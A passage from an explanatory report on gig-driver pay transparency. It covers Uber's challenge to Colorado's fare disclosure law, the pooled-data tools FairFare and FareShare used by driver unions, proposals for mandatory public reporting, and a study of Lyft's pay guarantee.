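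The objection about tolls has some merit. Suppose a rider pays $30, including a $4 toll, and the driver receives $15 plus $4 to cover the toll. The two main figures on the screen will be $30 and $15, so the rider may think Uber kept half the fare, when it kept at most $11, or 37 percent. The state replied that Uber could add any context it wanted, as long as the two figures the legislature considered most important stood out. An explanation in small type would correct the impression for riders who read it, but many may not.

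Judge Daniel Domenico refused on January 31 to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because the law lets drivers and riders sue platforms themselves, and an order against the two officials would not have stopped them. He also faulted Uber for suing late. The company had taken part in the legislative and administrative process for more than a year without raising the constitutional issue, and its delay left the state little time to gather evidence. Domenico also found it unclear whether the disclosures would confuse people or reduce tips, as Uber predicted.

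Domenico did not rule that the law was constitutional. He accepted that it might burden Uber's speech, particularly by dictating when the company made disclosures and making it give less prominence to its own explanations. Those questions would have gone to trial, but Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025) reported that Uber moved to drop the case on November 11, 2025, after settling with the labor department. The court filing did not give the settlement's terms.

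### Changes to tipping and driver rewards

During the case, Uber changed its app in Colorado. It told drivers that riders could no longer tip during a trip and that this would cost drivers millions of dollars a year. It also withdrew four rewards from its loyalty program: area preferences, which let drivers choose a part of Denver to work in for two hours a day; two kinds of telephone support; and extra chances to request trips toward a chosen destination.

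Uber blamed the law for all of this. A spokesperson said in Westword's *Uber Claims Transparency Law Complicates Rides and Takes Away Driver Perks* that riders had to see the driver's pay before tipping, and that the fare was not final until the trip ended. But the law allows the platform to show what the rider "will pay" and the driver "will receive." This wording lets platforms use expected amounts and accept tips before or during a ride, as the state's guidance confirms. If the fare changes, the platform can correct the figures.

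The dispute over rewards is less one-sided. Elliott Awatt, an Uber driver and union member, told Westword that nothing in the law required Uber to remove the rewards, and called the decision "strictly retaliation." Uber did not answer the newspaper's questions about which provisions had led to the removal. The reason was probably the ban on punishing drivers for refusing rides, which specifically covers access to support and to area and destination preferences. Uber had offered area preferences only to drivers who accepted a high proportion of offers, which the law no longer allowed.

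But Uber could have kept the rewards and changed the condition. In the guidance's example, a platform that used to offer priority support to drivers who accepted at least 90 percent of trips may instead offer it to drivers who have completed 100 rides in three months, because a driver can complete many rides while refusing many others. Awatt was therefore right that the law did not require Uber to abolish the rewards, but the law probably did require Uber to change how drivers qualified for them.

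The division published this version of the guidance three days after Uber moved to drop its lawsuit. Several passages cover matters Uber had complained about. For example, platforms may take a reasonable time to load the fare screen and may add information that is not misleading. The division can also be lenient about technical faults. If an outage hides the fare from one driver on ten trips, the fine to the state could be $100 instead of $1,000, provided the platform had tried to comply and fixed the problem quickly. The platform would still owe the driver a $1,000 penalty. Uber may have won some of these assurances in the settlement, but this is impossible to confirm because the terms are undisclosed.

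### What happened to tips

Uber predicted that tips would fall because riders would give up waiting for the fare screen, which it expected to take about a dozen seconds to load. On Westword's test ride soon after the change, the screen had still not loaded after five minutes. The reporter could still tip through the trip history or an email that arrived a minute after the ride. Lyft's changes caused almost no extra difficulty. Awatt reported that the driver's screen appeared promptly and that tips were about the same as before or higher.

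One ride and one driver's experience cannot show what happened to tips across the state. Rostain notes that Uber cited no data for its claim that tips had fallen, and that any fall might have resulted from Uber's own decision to end tipping during rides. Drivers had hoped that riders would tip more once they saw how little of the fare the driver received. Dalal told CITP in 2025 that the FairFare team was using its data to investigate this.

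FairFare is useful for such a study because it has trips from before and after February 2025, while the platforms' first reports to the state cover only the first half of 2026. But Uber stopped riders from tipping during trips at about the same time as it began showing them the driver's pay. A before-and-after comparison could not separate the effects of these two changes on tips. Comparing Colorado's Uber drivers with those in other states would not separate them either, because both changes came to Colorado together.

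## Can pooled worker data offset a platform's control of information?

Pooled records can weaken a platform's control of information about pay, but they leave out much of what the company knows. How much they help drivers also depends on whether anyone has to act on the figures. In Colorado, the union had to persuade legislators. The records were more directly useful in Washington State, where the same researchers later built a second tool, because wrongly deactivated drivers there already had a right to back pay.

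### The argument for pooling

Calacci and colleagues argue that platforms win policy disputes partly because only they have the data. If enough drivers pool their records, the union can reply with its own figures. The researchers call this "data rhetoric," a term from Vera Khovanskaya and Phoebe Sengers's 2019 study of data in US labor advocacy. A union that can argue in the same terms as the company should negotiate better, which should lead to better laws.

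The Colorado organizers felt better prepared to negotiate, but the link between the data and better laws is much weaker. Calacci and colleagues write that data plays only a small role in legislative campaigns. The organizers hoped to challenge the companies' public account of the industry, but they did not report using the figures for anything beyond the bill.

Monroy-Hernández, who puts support for worker organizations before academic research, told CITP that these organizations had found uses for the data that the researchers had not thought of. He also told Schwarz that the team hopes companies will share their data voluntarily, which would make FairFare unnecessary.

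### What the Colorado data could not do

Averages hide the cases that make people angry. If nine rides have a take rate of 25 percent and a tenth has one of 80 percent, the average is 30.5 percent, which sounds unremarkable, but a legislator is more likely to remember the tenth ride. Calacci and colleagues concluded that extreme examples often worked better in advocacy than aggregate data. A pool of records still has an advantage over a screenshot because the union can use it to find the extreme rides and show how rare they are, though it may not want to disclose their rarity.

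The organizers wanted data that supported their case. When the results showed that drivers had overestimated Uber's share, the organizers looked for other evidence that fit their members' accounts. Companies also choose favorable figures, but the union's figures were valuable largely because they seemed more credible than anecdotes. The union could lose that credibility by using only the results it liked.

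Drivers also can't tell from take rates why Uber offers a trip to one driver instead of another. For *Rideshare Transparency* (2024), Rao, Dalal and colleagues interviewed drivers and used a language model to sort drivers' comments from online forums. In their policy memo on the findings, Rao and colleagues report that, across more than a million comments, drivers lacked information about promotions, fares, routes and the allocation of trips. FairFare helps with the missing information about fares, but not with the other three.

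Researchers can use pooled records to measure some effects of a hidden system. Binns and colleagues found that after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, British drivers spent more time waiting for jobs and job allocation became less predictable. But records of completed trips do not show how the algorithm chose between drivers, because they do not include the offers it made to others.

FairFare also depends on Argyle and on what Uber chooses to put in drivers' accounts. If Uber removed rider prices, the tool could not calculate take rates for new trips. CITP reported in 2025 that the team hoped to keep calculating take rates even if Uber withheld data on individual rides, but it did not explain how.

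### FareShare and lost pay in Washington

Rao and colleagues worked with Drivers Union, which represents deactivated drivers in Washington, to design FareShare, the extension of FairFare that estimates lost pay. The union's staff began using it at the end of December 2024.

Seattle's rules on deactivation, which took effect in July 2021, set out how to calculate lost pay. The union divides the driver's earnings for the previous 12 weeks by 84 days, then multiplies this daily average by the number of days without access. A driver who had earned $12,600 in 12 weeks would average $150 a day, so 40 days of deactivation would come to $6,000 before interest. A state law replaced Seattle's scheme for deactivations from January 2023. It provides for back pay under an agreed formula, and the union still uses the 12-week average.

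Before FareShare, a union representative spent 20 to 25 minutes taking screenshots of the earnings pages on a driver's phone. Legal staff then spent another two to three hours typing the figures into a spreadsheet and calculating the interest separately. It was easy to collect August records from the wrong year, and a missing week could mean another appointment with the driver. Some drivers could not open the app after deactivation.

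To use FareShare, a driver links an Uber or Lyft account through FairFare. An attorney then selects the driver on a dashboard and enters the date of deactivation and, if applicable, reactivation. The tool calculates the lost pay, adds interest at 12 percent unless the attorney changes the rate, and produces a report for arbitration.

In the first three months, 122 users connected 178 accounts, and 143 of those accounts (78 Uber and 65 Lyft) delivered data. Collecting a driver's records took about 2.5 minutes instead of 25, and preparing a report took about two minutes instead of two to three hours. Rao and colleagues estimate that the tool could save more than 95 percent of the time spent on these tasks.

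The actual time saved was smaller because attorneys wanted several sources of evidence and did not yet fully trust the tool, so representatives kept taking screenshots and FareShare became an extra step. The two-minute figure also leaves out the hours it can take for records to arrive. The researchers watched only two attorneys prepare reports, and they evaluated speed, errors and ease of use but not whether drivers recovered more money.

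When an account delivered no data, the attorneys could not diagnose the problem themselves, and in some cases gave up on the tool. One attorney thought long-term use would require someone dedicated to technical support. Uber's login warnings also took up representatives' time.

The consent process also limited the data the union received. Drivers had to agree to take part in a university study and then click a separate button to share their records with the union. Some missed the button, which left attorneys without data they needed for negotiations. The researchers did not track how often this happened. Union staff wanted sharing to be the default, with union representatives explaining the terms.

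This makes sense for a driver's own claim, since the union needs the earnings records to pursue it. It is harder to justify for research, because a driver who wants their account back may not want to give a university years of trip locations. Rao and colleagues suggest that unions could run FareShare under their own consent terms and share data with researchers through separate agreements.

### Why records count for more in a compensation claim

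Unlike a legislator, who can ignore a take rate, an arbitrator who awards back pay has to set an amount. Under the 12-week formula, the driver's earnings records supply most of the information needed to calculate it. The formula uses the driver's own average, so the driver doesn't have to be typical, and the weaknesses of FairFare's Colorado sample don't affect the result.

The attorneys also used the records to check the companies' evidence. In one case, a company had left out a disputed trip in Vancouver, Washington, and the attorneys verified it using the coordinates in FareShare. They used a driver's Uber records to open negotiations with Lyft. One attorney said Lyft typically would not respond until the union had sent the earnings data.

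But most of the union's power came from the law. In November 2024, before FareShare was in use, staff told the researchers they had already helped more than 1,400 drivers regain access and recovered more than $3.5 million. Seattle's original rules also made withholding information less useful to a platform. If the platform neither provided a driver's earnings nor accepted the union's evidence of them, the calculation used a fixed $200 a day, which the city adjusted for inflation. For the driver in the earlier example, who averaged $150, withholding the records would have cost the company an extra $50 a day.

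### The call for mandatory public reporting

In their June 2024 memo, Rao and colleagues propose that governments require platforms to publish "rideshare transparency reports" with much more data on rides, drivers, algorithmic management and company policies. Every month, platforms would release data on all trips in a given area, both as files anyone could download and through an API for researchers. The law would protect drivers and researchers who used the data. The reports would not depend on volunteers or on Argyle.

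Platforms object to disclosure on grounds of privacy, trade secrets and cost. On cost, the memo cites Chicago, which already publishes rideshare data. City officials told the researchers that this cost roughly $65,000 a year, after $35,000 for setup. On trade secrets, Rao and colleagues reply that companies could disclose an algorithm's inputs and outputs without publishing its code. But a competitor with enough of that data could still learn a good deal about a company's pricing.

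Privacy is the hardest of the three. Chicago protects people by removing identifying details and grouping some of the data. Calacci and colleagues complain that the public data from Chicago and New York omit drivers' demographics and whether they work full-time, and that researchers cannot link other information to individual drivers. But restoring those details would make drivers easier to identify. A claim like those in Washington requires one person's complete earnings, so a public dataset that protected drivers well would be of little use for it.

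Public data can still expose patterns that no single driver could see. Researchers used Chicago's data to find price differences between neighborhoods, although the platforms replied that the analysis had overlooked factors such as time of day and trip purpose. Rao and colleagues also point to Facebook's public ad library, which enabled research that contributed to lawsuits and changes in how the company handled housing and job ads.

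The memo warns of "transparency washing," in which a company publishes information that improves its image while helping it avoid regulation. Calacci and colleagues add that disclosure does little unless someone analyzes the data and enforces the rules. Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company uses algorithms in the United States, including for matching. Such a report may help drivers understand the system, but Uber decides what to put in it, and drivers cannot use a general explanation to check whether a particular payment was correct.

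In *The Empowering App-Based Workers Act* (2026), the National Employment Law Project (NELP) supports a bill that would require platforms to provide detailed pay statements and tell workers how automated tools affect their pay and access to jobs. The bill would also forbid platforms to use personal or behavioral data in setting pay. A transparency law alone would allow this practice as long as platforms disclosed it.

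### The study of Lyft's change to pay and transparency

In February 2024, Lyft voluntarily began showing drivers in its major markets what the rider had paid for each trip and how much went to external fees, Lyft and the driver. It also guaranteed them at least 70 percent of their riders' payments each week after external fees. Three months later, it extended both changes nationwide.

Lyft's guarantee is less generous than it sounds because Lyft subtracts external fees before calculating the driver's share. If riders pay $1,000 and external fees take $200, the driver is guaranteed 70 percent of the remaining $800. That is $560, or 56 percent of what riders paid. NELP's *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025) calls this "deceptive math" and objects that Lyft did not specify the costs it subtracted.

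Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, studied the effects in Los Angeles and two neighboring markets. Lyft gave them records of about 47 million rides. They compared drivers who had come under the new terms with similar drivers who had not, and in some analyses with the same drivers a year earlier. They estimated that the changes raised weekly driving hours by 8.6 to 33.3 percent, depending on the method. Lyft's hourly revenue from these drivers rose by at least 10.5 percent.

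It is hard to tell how much of this came from transparency, because the guarantee began at the same time. Drivers who had received more than 70 percent in every earlier week increased their hours by 30.7 percent, compared with 41.7 percent for other drivers. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that transparency had its own effect, since the first group had less to gain from the guarantee. But those drivers may still have valued the guarantee as protection against bad weeks.

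Another difficulty is that drivers came under the new terms only by completing a trip in the Los Angeles market, so people who were already driving more were more likely to count as affected. The researchers tried to correct for this, and their lowest estimate comes from a stricter comparison of 1,335 drivers with their own activity the year before. The effect faded somewhat over the following 12 weeks.

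Even the lower estimates give some support to Monroy-Hernández's hope for voluntary disclosure, because a company that earns more after becoming more open has a reason to disclose. Li and colleagues go further, suggesting that earnings floors set by platforms could substitute for minimum pay laws. But a company can withdraw a voluntary guarantee when it stops being profitable, and can decide which costs to deduct.

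The researchers received no payment from Lyft but needed its cooperation. Their main dataset covers 75,482 drivers, compared with FairFare's 45 in Colorado. However, a company that controls access to such records can choose which questions outsiders study, whereas FairFare's researchers did not need Uber's permission to study its take rate.

### FairFare's growth and present status

By late November 2024, more than 500 drivers across the country had contributed over 800,000 rides to FairFare. In December 2025, Schwarz put the total at four million rides, about five times as many, though the number of contributors had grown much more slowly. Daily updates to existing accounts probably explain part of the difference, and some new contributors may have had unusually long trip histories. The total may also include Lyft trips collected for FareShare, which would not necessarily have the rider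 prices needed to calculate take rates.

FairFare appears to have been running at the start of 2026 but may have closed since. Schwarz wrote in December 2025 that it would remain useful until companies shared their data, and WAO still listed it as a tool in January 2026, with no notice of closure. Civic Tech Field Guide marks the project as ended but gives no reason, and the team's own pages do not confirm this, so the directory may be wrong.

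If FairFare has closed, researchers could still use its existing records to study past take rates. The loss would be more serious for FareShare because it relies on FairFare's sign-up process to collect each newly deactivated driver's recent earnings.
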